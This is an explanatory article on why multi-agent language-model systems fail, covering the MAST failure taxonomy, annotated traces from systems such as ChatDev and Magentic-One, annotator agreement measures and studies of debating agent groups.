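# How multi-agent language-model systems fail: what annotated runs show

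## What is a multi-agent language-model system, and when has it failed?

A multi-agent language-model system is a set of language-model agents that exchange messages or files to complete one task. An agent is a language model with instructions, a running record of its conversation and usually some tools it can call, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agents may all run on the same model, called the base model, and differ only in their instructions. Several of the best-known systems date from the summer of 2023, and some of them imitate a software company, with one agent acting as product manager and another as programmer. Multi-agent systems often fail, and since 2025 researchers have read and labelled thousands of failed runs to find out why. They still disagree about how much of the trouble comes from the way people put the agents together and how much from the weakness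 of the base model.

Definitions vary a little. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to work in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and starting again. Under this definition, a system is multi-agent if two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. They can do this by sending messages or just by writing to the same folder. Two copies of the same agent count as two agents because each keeps its own record of what has happened.

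### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks three agents for a playable version of Gomoku, the board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to line up five wins. (*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same game as its example task.) The first agent, a planner, writes a short specification: a 15-by-15 board, black moves first, five in a row wins. It passes the specification to a programmer. This is a handoff, a point where one agent passes work or information to another. The programmer writes the code and hands the files to a tester, which starts the program, places five black stones side by side, sees a message that black has won and replies that the game works. The tester is this system's verifier, the agent or step whose job is to check the others' work. The run ends there. Its trace is the full record of every message, tool call and result.

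Developers define this procedure in a framework, the software that sets the agents' roles, the order of work and the stopping rules. For the stopping rule, *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lets a developer either tell an agent in plain English to reply with a set word once everything is done, or write a line of Python that caps the number of replies. The plain-English rule works only if the model can tell that the task is finished, while the cap ends the run whether or not it is.

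The developer also decides what a handoff contains. In ChatDev, each phase receives the solutions from earlier phases but not the conversations that led to them, because Qian and colleagues wanted to avoid overloading the agents with text. Presumably, a doubt raised in conversation but left out of the solution therefore never reaches the agents in later phases.

### How developers arrange the agents

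Seven systems come up repeatedly in the research on failure:

- ChatDev: a simulated software company in which pairs of agents work through design, coding and testing.
- MetaGPT: a simulated software company that works as an assembly line of documents.
- HyperAgent: a planner and three helpers that repair and extend existing software.
- AG2: an offshoot of AutoGen, and more a kit for building conversing agents than a system with one fixed arrangement.
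- Magentic-One: Microsoft's general-purpose team for tasks on the web and in files.
- OpenManus: an open-source general-purpose assistant that takes the commercial agent Manus as its model.
- The AppWorld system: a supervisor with a separate agent for each app, for errands across simulated apps such as email and music.

MetaGPT is the clearest example of an assembly line. Its product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, the architect turns the requirements into a list of files and interfaces, the project manager splits the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code and the tester checks it. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) made the agents exchange structured documents instead of chat, arguing that free conversation distorts information, as in a game of telephone. Each agent starts only after it receives the document it needs. The last stage can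 loop, with the tester in the original release getting up to five rounds of writing a test, running the code and debugging the error, according to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026).

In a hierarchy, agents higher up break the task down and direct those below. ChatDev is partly hierarchical, since in every subtask one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out, back and forth until they agree. *HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer example. A Planner does the hard reasoning and sends subtasks to a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs tests. A small model condenses the helpers' logs before the Planner reads them, which adds another handoff where details can be lost. Phan and colleagues call this design centralised and other researchers call it hierarchical,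 so these labels are only a rough guide.

A supervisor with a group of specialists is close to a single-level hierarchy. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) puts an Orchestrator in charge of a web agent, a file agent, a coder and a terminal that runs code and contains no language model. At every step the Orchestrator writes down whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent goes next and what instruction that agent gets. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong and revises the plan, and every agent starts again with a cleared memory. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a supervisor that only picked the next speaker, performance on their development tasks fell by 31%.

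The arrangement also concentrates risk in the supervisor. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so a supervisor that splits it badly or picks the wrong specialist spoils the work of every agent below it.

In a debating group, several agents answer the same question instead of dividing up the work. They read each other's answers and revise their own, and after a few rounds the system takes a vote or has a judge agent choose. Wu and colleagues cite early work from 2023 in which exchanges between agents improved factual accuracy and reasoning. The closest arrangement in the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues is a "collaborative swarm" with no central control, which they warn is prone to groupthink.

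Organisations still made little deliberate use of any of these designs in mid-2026, judging by the industry consultations Reid and colleagues held for their 2026 report. The exception was coding tools, some of which start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

### A wrong result, an error, a failure mode and a root cause

Suppose the user plays the Gomoku program and finds that it misses some diagonal wins. The wrong final result is the game, which does not do what the user asked. The error in the trace is the step where the programmer wrote a win check that covers rows, columns and only one of the two diagonal directions. A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which runs go wrong, defined so that different readers can recognise it. Here a reader would probably mark something like "incomplete verification", because the tester tried one horizontal line and declared success. This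 mark is a label, and a trace can have several.

The root cause, the earlier event or design choice without which the run would have succeeded, is harder to identify. There are at least three candidates in the Gomoku trace: the programmer made a mistake, the planner wrote "five in a row" without mentioning diagonals, and the developer who wrote the tester's instructions may have asked it only to check that the program starts. We can't tell which it was by reading the trace. Someone would have to change the specification or the instructions and run the system again more than once, because language models choose their words partly at random and one run can succeed by luck.

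Failure modes also appear in runs that succeed. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, labelled 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2. That makes sense for this job, since an engineer also rechecks a gauge to see whether a repair has held. Sebin and colleagues call other failure modes fatal because they appeared mainly in failed runs. But this is a correlation, and their classification is inconsistent. They name incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models they tested, but later in the same article list it among the flaws from which a system can recover.

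### The failure rates of 2025

In 2025, Berkeley researchers published MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes, and reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7% for six of the seven systems.

| System | Benchmark | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | OlympiadBench: competition problems in mathematics and physics | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev: small programs to write from a description | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA: questions that need web searches, files and code | 62.0% |
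| ChatDev | ProgramDev | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | SWE-bench Lite: real bug reports from Python projects | 74.7% |
| AppWorld system | AppWorld, the harder test set: errands across simulated apps | 86.7% |

The figures in this table can't be used to rank the systems, because almost every row uses a different test. GAIA compares an answer with a target string, while SWE-bench runs unit tests on the repaired code. Failure rates also depend on the base models. The HyperAgent figure matches one of five configurations that Phan and colleagues reported, each with its own mix of models. Those configurations solved from 11% to 26% of the same 300 bug reports. Magentic-One's 62% failure rate matches a version with OpenAI's o1-preview in the planning and coding roles. With GPT-4o throughout, it failed 68% of the time, but each figure has a margin of about five points, so the gap could be partly noise.

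Only ChatDev and MetaGPT share a benchmark, and which one does better depends on how success is defined. Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT completed 100% of the tasks in their own evaluation. Qian and colleagues found that only 41% of MetaGPT's programs compiled and ran directly, against 88% of ChatDev's. On ProgramDev, however, MetaGPT did slightly better than ChatDev, which failed two times in three. These results could all be correct, because a program can run without doing what was asked, as the Gomoku game with the missing diagonal shows.

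The rates are also out of date, because Fourney and colleagues ran their experiments between August and October 2024 on base models that developers have since replaced several times.

### From failure rates to labelled traces

A success rate shows how often a system fails but not why. Sebin and colleagues give the example of a system that succeeds 14% of the time on ITBench, a benchmark of IT maintenance tasks. In the other 86% of runs, the agents might have forgotten earlier information, invented a command or never stopped. Each failure needs a different fix, and a developer who has only the score can do little but adjust the instructions by guesswork.

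Traces are long, and Fourney and colleagues judged in 2024 that reading their logs by hand would cost too much, so they used GPT-4o. The model wrote a post-mortem of each run that proposed a root cause, attached a few short codes, and then merged similar codes over repeated rounds. It started without a list of codes, and the researchers used 200 randomly chosen logs to build one. The most common code covered agents that persisted with an unproductive action, such as repeating the same failed web search. The second most common covered tasks that agents marked complete without enough checking.

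This was a useful first survey, but it had two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o was also the base model for most of the agents under study, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Second, the post-mortems identified root causes by interpreting logs, which is weaker evidence than changing a run and getting the right result.

Lists like this one start from traces, so their makers can count how often each failure mode occurs. Other lists come from expert reasoning. In their 2025 report Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, picked out six failure modes for agents under one organisation's control:

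- errors that cascade from one agent to the next
- breakdowns in communication
- weaknesses that agents share because they run on similar models
- conformity, where agents reinforce each other's mistakes
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want
- individual goals that add up to a bad joint outcome

Reid and colleagues also distinguish a failure mode from a risk, which includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Their August 2026 report for the Australian government extends this work to agents that interact across company boundaries or on the open internet. They describe that selection, too, as incomplete.

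Neither report bases its list on a count of labelled runs, and for some of these dangers such a count would not help much. A weakness that agents share would be hard to see in a single trace; someone would need many runs in which the same input causes every agent to make mistakes. Annotators also cannot label failures between different companies' agents when those agents have barely begun to deal with each other. But developers need annotated runs to find out whether poor checking is more common than lost information, or whether a newer model has made either rarer, because they cannot learn this from expert reasoning.

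### Measuring agreement between annotators

Counts of labels mean little unless different readers would apply the same labels to the same trace. The usual measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for one failure mode, such as step repetition. Both mark it in 20 traces, neither marks it in 60, and each alone marks it in another 10. They agree on 80 of the 100 traces, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator marks 30 traces in total. If they were marking at random at that rate, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and neither would mark it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement,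 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa measures only consistency, so two annotators who misread a definition in the same way can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when a failure mode is rare. If two annotators each mark five traces out of 100, and only one trace is marked by both, they still agree on 92 traces, 91 of which neither marked. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The 92% alone would make the labels seem far more reliable than they are.

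## How was the best-known taxonomy built, and what are its fourteen failure modes?

The best-known list of ways multi-agent systems fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading traces before choosing categories. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task's aim, and they searched the trace for what had gone wrong.

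### From 150 traces to fourteen definitions

Cemri and colleagues started with five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AG2 and the AppWorld system. They chose systems that differed in purpose and organisation so that the list would not just describe the failures of one design, and they collected at least 30 traces from each, about 150 in all. AG2 solved problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics questions altered to catch models out. The other four worked on the same benchmarks as in the table of 2025 failure rates. The researchers made one of these benchmarks, ProgramDev, themselves, and its requests range from a two-player chess game to a body-mass-index calculator. Examples of such programs are common online, so failures on ProgramDev are hard to blame on the difficulty of the task.

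Six people with experience of agent systems read the traces using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They wrote a short note, or code, for each problem they saw and compared it with the existing codes to see whether it was the same problem. For example, one annotator might write "tester tried only one line of stones" for the Gomoku run, and another might write "reviewer only checked that the code compiles" for a chess program. Both notes seem to describe the same failure mode, a check that leaves out something important. The annotators continued until new traces stopped revealing new problems, a point called saturation. They then grouped the codes into failure modes and the failure modes into categories.

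The six annotators read quickly. A trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on the work. If the six divided the traces evenly, 20 hours comes to about 48 minutes per trace, or five lines a second. Much of a trace is code and program output that a reader can skim, but at that speed a reader could easily miss a fault that shows only when comparing two distant messages.

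Three of the annotators then tested the definitions by independently marking which failure modes occurred in the same five traces. Their marks barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.24, so they went back over those traces and split, merged, added and deleted modes until they agreed about every mode in every trace. They tested the new definitions on five fresh traces, one from each system, and later on another five, because reusing the first five would have been circular. Kappa averaged 0.88 over these two later rounds. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours, in addition to the labelling.

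Once Cemri and colleagues had finished writing the definitions, they gave them to OpenAI's o1 model with examples of each failure mode and had it label the remaining traces. They also added traces from two systems they had not used to develop the list, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 describes a collection that had grown to 1,642 traces. The language model assigned nearly all the labels behind the published percentages.

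The count of fourteen depends on the researchers' choices. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had eighteen modes in four categories, which four annotators worked out from a similar set of traces. In the March 2025 version, Cemri and colleagues cut the main list to fourteen modes in three categories, but a diagram of their method still shows fifteen, including "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking". They made some of these cuts to exclude problems of speed and cost, because they wanted the list to cover only whether a system gets its task right.

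### The fourteen failure modes

The shares in this table come from the final collection of 1,642 traces.

| Category | Failure mode | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeyed task specification | The work breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeyed role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned job and behaves like another agent | 1.5% |
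| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo a step they have already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out of an agent's record, and it carries on from an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they do not recognise that it is time to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over without good reason and may lose the progress made | 2.2% |
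| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead without asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task to something irrelevant or unproductive | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives information or advice and does not take it into account | 1.9% |
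| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Agents end a conversation or task before they have exchanged what they need or met the goal | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves out something important | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not properly validate the result | 9.1% |

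The five modes under system design usually appear while the agents are working. Cemri and colleagues group them together because they trace them to choices made before the run about how to arrange the agents, what instructions to give them or how to handle their records. The category name therefore reflects a theory about causes. An annotator who marks step repetition has seen agents repeat a step, but has not shown that a different design would have prevented it.

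The middle category, "misalignment" between agents, is also broader than its name suggests. It contains a third of the labels, but about two fifths of those are for reasoning-action mismatch, which can occur in a single agent working alone, as can drifting off task. The modes that can hardly occur without a second agent are disobeyed roles, withheld information and ignored input, and together they account for little more than 4% of all labels. The category's name could easily lead readers to overestimate how many communication failures between agents the annotator marked.

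All these percentages are shares of labels. Because many traces have several, a share of labels can be far smaller than the share of runs in which the failure mode occurs. One of the breakdowns in the final version makes the difference plain. It covers 400 runs with 1,887 labels between them, or about 4.7 labels per run. Step repetition appears in 327 of the runs, which is 82%, but it makes up only 17% of the labels. Since a run gets each label at most once, the conversion is simple:

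share of runs = share of labels × average number of labels per run

If the whole collection also averaged 4.7 labels per run, withheld information would occur in about 4% of runs, disobeyed roles in 7% and lost history in 13%. These figures are rough because the average may differ elsewhere in the collection. They are still low compared with the figure for step repetition, the most common failure mode. Reasoning-action mismatch and not knowing when to stop come next, and the three most common modes together make up 41% of all labels.

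A failure mode can be common without doing much harm. Step repetition also appeared in most of the successful runs that Sebin and colleagues studied, where rechecking was part of the job. But a single withheld fact can make a task impossible. The rare modes may also be harder to spot. An annotator only has to notice the same action twice to identify a repeated step, but identifying withheld information requires comparing what an agent had in its record with what it sent, and judging whether the missing part mattered to the recipient.

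MAST leaves out some inefficient behaviour. In one AppWorld trace, the user wanted the first ten songs of a playlist. The supervisor and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to fetch them one at a time, although the Spotify agent could have fetched all ten with a single call. Because the answer can still be right, Cemri and colleagues count this as inefficiency and don't label it, even though they found that such inefficiency can multiply cost or running time by ten or more. They also excluded cases in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text, because this happens with a single call to a single model. By that reasoning, step repetition fits poorly on the list, since it often wastes time without spoiling the result and one agent can do it alone.

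### How the breakdowns look in a trace

**A disobeyed role.** In ChatDev, a chief executive agent and a chief product officer agent discuss a new program and decide what to build. Cemri and colleagues found that the product officer sometimes defined the product and made the final decisions alone. In some traces, it ended the discussion before they had fully addressed the user's constraints. Only the solution is passed to later phases, so the program could easily omit a constraint they never discussed.

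This could happen because the agents' difference in rank existed mainly in their job titles. Either agent could apparently end the conversation, since the researchers later changed the instructions so that only the superior could. A human product officer would know from working life that the chief executive has the last word. A language model may well have learned the same convention from its training text, but nothing in ChatDev enforced it.

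In their March version, Cemri and colleagues compared this failure with findings about high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Such organisations have a strict hierarchy, which an agent violates when it oversteps its role, and a habit of deferring to expertise, which an agent undermines when it fails to ask for clarification. The researchers took these parallels as support for their taxonomy, but the support is weak because they drew the parallels after they had the list, and almost any list of group failures would match some advice about running organisations. Disobeyed roles were also one of the rarest labels in that version, at 1.6%.

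**Withheld information.** The clearest published trace comes from the AppWorld system. It runs as follows:

1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in to the phone app with an email address and a password.
2. The phone agent opens the app's documentation, which states that the username is the account's phone number.
3. The phone agent tries to log in with the email address anyway.
4. The app returns the message that the credentials are invalid.
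5. The phone agent reports to the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right username and password. It does not mention the phone number.
6. The supervisor does not ask what kind of username the app expects. After a few more exchanges it marks the task as failed.

The system's design contributed to this. One agent was told to read the documentation, while another decided which credentials to use. As far as the trace shows, the supervisor learned about the app only through the phone agent's messages, and the phone agent wasn't required to include the login rules in its report. A report template with a field for "what the documentation requires" might have prevented the failure.

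Cemri and colleagues use this trace to illustrate information withholding, but other labels fit it as well. The phone agent had documentation of the right format but used the wrong one, which looks like a reasoning-action mismatch. The supervisor failed to ask for clarification, and the failed logins are repeated steps. The word "withholding" also suggests that the agent knew the right format and kept it back, but the trace establishes only that the documentation was in the agent's record. That line of the documentation may have had no effect on the model's output, in which case the same lapse would explain both the wrong login and the incomplete report.

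**Lost conversation history** occurs when information reaches an agent but later drops out of its record. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a framework has to shorten or summarise long conversations. Suppose the Gomoku programmer fixes the missing diagonal check after the tester complains. The conversation then grows too long, and the framework cuts the latest exchanges. The programmer goes back to the older version of the code, and the diagonal check is missing again. The programmer's reasoning may look sound, because it follows sensibly from an outdated record.

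The definition of lost history covers only unexpected losses. Magentic-One, for example, clears its agents' memories on purpose when the team has stalled. An agent that then repeats an old mistake may look as if it has lost its history by accident, so an annotator needs to know how the framework works to tell the difference. The most similar failure mode in MAST is conversation reset, in which the dialogue itself starts over. A reset is easier to notice because the participants may greet each other and restate the task, while agents that have lost history may carry on smoothly from the wrong point.

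**Premature termination.** ChatDev's product officer, who closed a discussion before the constraints were settled, is an example of this as well as of disobeying a role. ChatDev's original layout made early endings more likely because work never returned to an earlier phase. The run ended with the last phase, whether or not anyone had dealt with the reviewers' complaints. Cemri and colleagues found this failure to be a particular problem in the AppWorld system, where the phone-app task ended when the supervisor gave up, although another agent's record already contained the fact that would have solved it.

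The same rule can lead an agent to stop too early or fail to stop. Under AutoGen's plain-English rule, for example, an agent may write the agreed stopping word too soon or never write it. MAST puts early stops (6.2% of the labels) under task verification and missed stops (12.4%) under system design, so a developer who wants to know how often the stopping rule causes trouble has to look in both categories.

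**Missing or superficial verification.** A user asked ChatDev for a two-player terminal chess game that took moves in ordinary chess notation, such as "Qd4". The finished program asked for the coordinates of the square a piece was leaving and the square it was going to. This is a disobeyed task specification, which a reviewer would have found immediately by entering one move in the requested notation. ChatDev's reviewer checked whether the code compiled and had adequate comments, but did not run the program or compare it with the rules of chess, so it also missed that the game accepted illegal moves. A tic-tac-toe program that announced the wrong winner passed review in a similar way.

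ChatDev had a review phase, but it checked only the code itself, such as whether it compiled and had comments. Those things are easy to check without knowing what the program is for, while checking a chess game requires working out which moves to try. Cemri and colleagues argue that a system needs checks at several levels, from individual pieces of code up to the purpose of the whole program.

An unclear specification or a bad handoff is still a fault, even if a later check could have exposed it. The March version makes this point in reply to the objection that every failure is really a verification failure, since a perfect verifier would have caught it. It treats verification as only the last line of defence. Another problem with the objection is that after a verifier rejects a chess program, some agent still has to write a better one. If the specification already omits the user's requirement,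 the next attempt may fail in the same way.

In April, Cemri and colleagues went further and wrote that MAST attributes a failure to its origin when the verifier only fails to catch it. A trace can still get both labels, and in the chess run both would be correct. The April version also reports that ChatDev and MetaGPT, which have explicit verifiers, had fewer total failures than the systems without them. That comparison is as unreliable as a ranking by failure rate, because the tasks differed.

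In another group of ChatDev traces, the task was to build Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. In one trace, the programmer agent went through seven cycles of conversation with the chief technology officer, the chief creative officer and others without updating its first version of the code. The game worked but had only five words. As with the early endings, ChatDev's layout let the work move to the next phase without any sign that the previous one had changed anything.

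To test whether the request had been too vague, Cemri and colleagues tried again with a prompt that ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a new random word each day. ChatDev still produced a fixed list, and the new program had additional errors, such as accepting invalid input. The researchers concluded that the problem lay in how the system interprets a specification. This is plausible, but the second request was harder to fulfil as well as clearer about what the user wanted, which makes the test less conclusive. A program without any list has to get its words from somewhere else, such as an online dictionary, and even the real Wordle draws its daily word from a list prepared in advance.

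They are more careful when they discuss the label in general. A system can disobey a task specification because its roles or phases are badly designed, because the user wrote a poor prompt, because the model did not understand the instruction, or because it understood and still did not comply. All four causes are marked in the same row of the table, although each needs a different fix.

### Why one symptom can have three labels

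Missing information shows the difficulty best. Suppose the Gomoku planner learns from the user that diagonal lines count, and the finished game ignores diagonals. At the end of the run the symptom is simply that the programmer did not use a fact it needed. Depending on what happened in between, the correct label differs:

- The planner left diagonals out of the specification. This is information withholding.
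- The planner wrote them down, and the programmer had the specification in its record but did not act on it. This is ignored input.
- The programmer received the specification, but the framework had cut it from the record by the time the programmer wrote the win check. This is lost conversation history.

To choose between them, an annotator has to follow the fact through the trace and find where it disappears. The messages alone may not be enough. They show that the planner sent the specification, but only the full text given to the model when it wrote its output shows whether the specification was still there. Without that text, the annotator can't tell ignored input from lost history.

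The distinction matters because the repairs have little in common. A planner that omits facts needs different instructions or a form to fill in, while a framework that cuts the wrong messages needs a better way of shortening records. The remaining case is the hardest to fix, because models sometimes overlook details in a long text even when the text is complete. Cemri and colleagues list long inputs as another possible source of missing information. MAST has no separate label for this, so an annotator would probably mark it as ignored input.

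The researchers defend the fine division on these grounds but acknowledge a drawback. In the April version, the correlations between the three main categories were low, from 0.17 to 0.32, which they took to mean that the categories capture different things. Correlations between individual failure modes were as high as 0.63, and the researchers warned that a language-model annotator might confuse modes with similar symptoms. Correlation alone can't show whether it does, since two labels may occur together either because the annotator confuses them or because one fault leads to the other, as when a withheld username leads to repeated logins.

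*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, describes a later scheme called AgentAsk, which sorts problems in individual handoffs into four types: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. AgentAsk is narrower than MAST, since it has no category for an agent that repeats its own steps, but it focuses the annotator on one message at a time. MAST is still used as a general vocabulary. For example, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of systems that learn how to arrange their own agents, uses MAST's fourteen modes and three categories to describe errors in traces.

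### Why the percentages differ between versions

Cemri and colleagues published three sets of MAST percentages, in March, April and October 2025. They also renamed the categories. The first category was "specification and system design failures" in March, "specification issues" in April and "system design issues" in the final version. The taxonomy itself was called MASFT in the March version. The fourteen modes kept their names, but many of their percentages changed considerably.

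| | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 151 | more than 200 | 1,642 |
| System design, all modes | 37.2% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment, all modes | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Task verification, all modes | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Disobeyed task specification | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Step repetition | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
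| Failure to ask for clarification | 2.1% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

In the March version, the most common label was disobeying the task specification, followed by incorrect verification, so a developer reading it would have put effort into verification. By October, step repetition was the most common label and incorrect verification had dropped to fifth.

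The obvious explanation is that the collection changed. The April figures include Magentic-One and OpenManus, and Cemri and colleagues single out OpenManus for repeating steps, so step repetition should have risen. The October collection is about eight times the size of the April one. Because the shares add up to 100%, adding many labels of one kind lowers the share of every other kind, even if those failures are as common as before.

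This cannot be the whole explanation, though. The March percentages all convert to whole numbers of labels if the total was 382, and the April percentages do if it was 601. If those totals are right, incorrect verification fell from 52 labels to 40 between March and April, withheld information fell from 23 to 10, and ignored input fell from 18 to 1. Adding traces can only raise these counts, so the researchers must have replaced or relabelled some of the old traces. Failure to ask for clarification rose from 8 labels to 70, a large jump for a collection that grew by perhaps a third.

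Relabelling would be enough to produce shifts like these. The same o1 model did most of the labelling in both versions, but a small change to the definitions or examples in its instructions could move many borderline cases from one mode to another. The phone-agent trace is one such case, since an annotator could defend marking it as withheld information, a failure to ask or a reasoning-action mismatch. Withheld information went down between March and April while the other two went up. This is consistent with borderline cases moving but doesn't prove it, because new traces could have produced part of the pattern.

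The systems' failure rates also changed. AG2's rose from 15.2% in March to 41.0% in April because the March figure comes from GSM-Plus, which contains school mathematics, and the April figure comes from OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems. The changes on ProgramDev are harder to explain. ChatDev's failure rate fell from 75% to 66.7%, while MetaGPT's rose from 34% to 60%. ChatDev's March result corresponds to 8 successes in 32 tasks, but no whole number of successes in 32 gives April's 33.3% success rate, so the set of tasks or the number of runs per task had presumably changed.

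System design is the largest category in all three versions. Disobeyed roles never exceed 1.6% of the labels, and lost history stays between 2.4% and 3.3%. Only step repetition and disobeyed task specifications are above 10% in every version, and both can occur with a single agent.

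## How do groups of agents that debate an answer go wrong?

Most of the systems used to build MAST divide a task between agents, so in a typical failure one agent does its part badly or does not pass it on. In a debating group, every agent answers the whole question, and the group can end up with a wrong answer even when an agent had the right one at the start.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in all ten possible combinations. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Each group voted on its first answers, debated for two rounds and voted again. The second vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of these differences were within the margin of error, but the largest exceeded it, with the accuracy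 of two Mistral agents and one Llama agent falling from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Six of the ten groups improved in mathematics.

Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not help, and in many cases the agents gave up more right answers than they did without the promised payoff.

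An agent in a debate may change its answer because of peer pressure or because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They took exam questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, and 37% of the answers changed. Agents that kept their answer switched to a peer's answer 29% of the time once they saw what the others had chosen. Those switches included 349 corrections and 295 new errors. When a peer had the right answer, agents that were wrong adopted it more often than agents that were right abandoned theirs (33% against 24%, adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer).

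So peers do change agents' answers, though not mainly for the worse. But the group's majority vote was no more accurate when agents read each other's reasoning than when they only reconsidered alone. It was right on 77.35% of all questions in both cases.

### A taxonomy of failed debates

The largest study of failed debates is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026). They ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They excluded the failures that ended after a single round, which left 3,211 debates to classify.

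Groups usually had three, five or seven agents. In most tasks, the agents first answered independently and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In later rounds they saw the others' answers, confidence and reasons, and could revise their own. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models had 3 billion to 120 billion parameters and are well behind the best models of 2026. The agents answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, and wrote short programs. Pitre and colleagues did not study long projects in which agents use many tools or work through shared files, so their percentages can't be applied to systems like ChatDev or Magentic-One.

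To build the taxonomy, the researchers had GPT-5.4-nano condense each failed debate into an evidence card. The card described how each agent's answer changed and what went wrong from round to round, with supporting evidence. The model then added three to eight short tags, such as "ignored evidence" or "answer drift". It sorted the tags into six broad categories the researchers had chosen in advance, leaving out tags that fitted poorly. The researchers grouped the leftover tags by similarity and added a failure mode for each group with a clear common theme. They divided any failure mode that grew beyond 600 entries. The final list has 26 failure modes, three of which have subtypes.

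| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failed debates | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group does not repair an error, or loses a better answer | 94.9% | Persistent wrong framing (62.1%) |
| Consensus and decision | The group settles on an answer for poor reasons | 83.4% | Premature consensus (59.6%) |
| Coordination | The moderator, the roles or the order of turns cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure (42.9%) |
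| Tools and evidence | Agents do not find, share or correctly read evidence | 44.5% | Evidence not found or wrongly matched (22.3%) |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the task or draws a bad inference | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption (23.8%) |
| Communication | Agents do not properly exchange or challenge reasons | 14.2% | Contribution with little content (5.8%) |

Unlike the MAST percentages, these are shares of debates, so they add up to far more than 100%. Persistent wrong framing means agents keep a flawed reading of the question after a correction or another reading comes up. Premature consensus means they agree without checking the answer independently.

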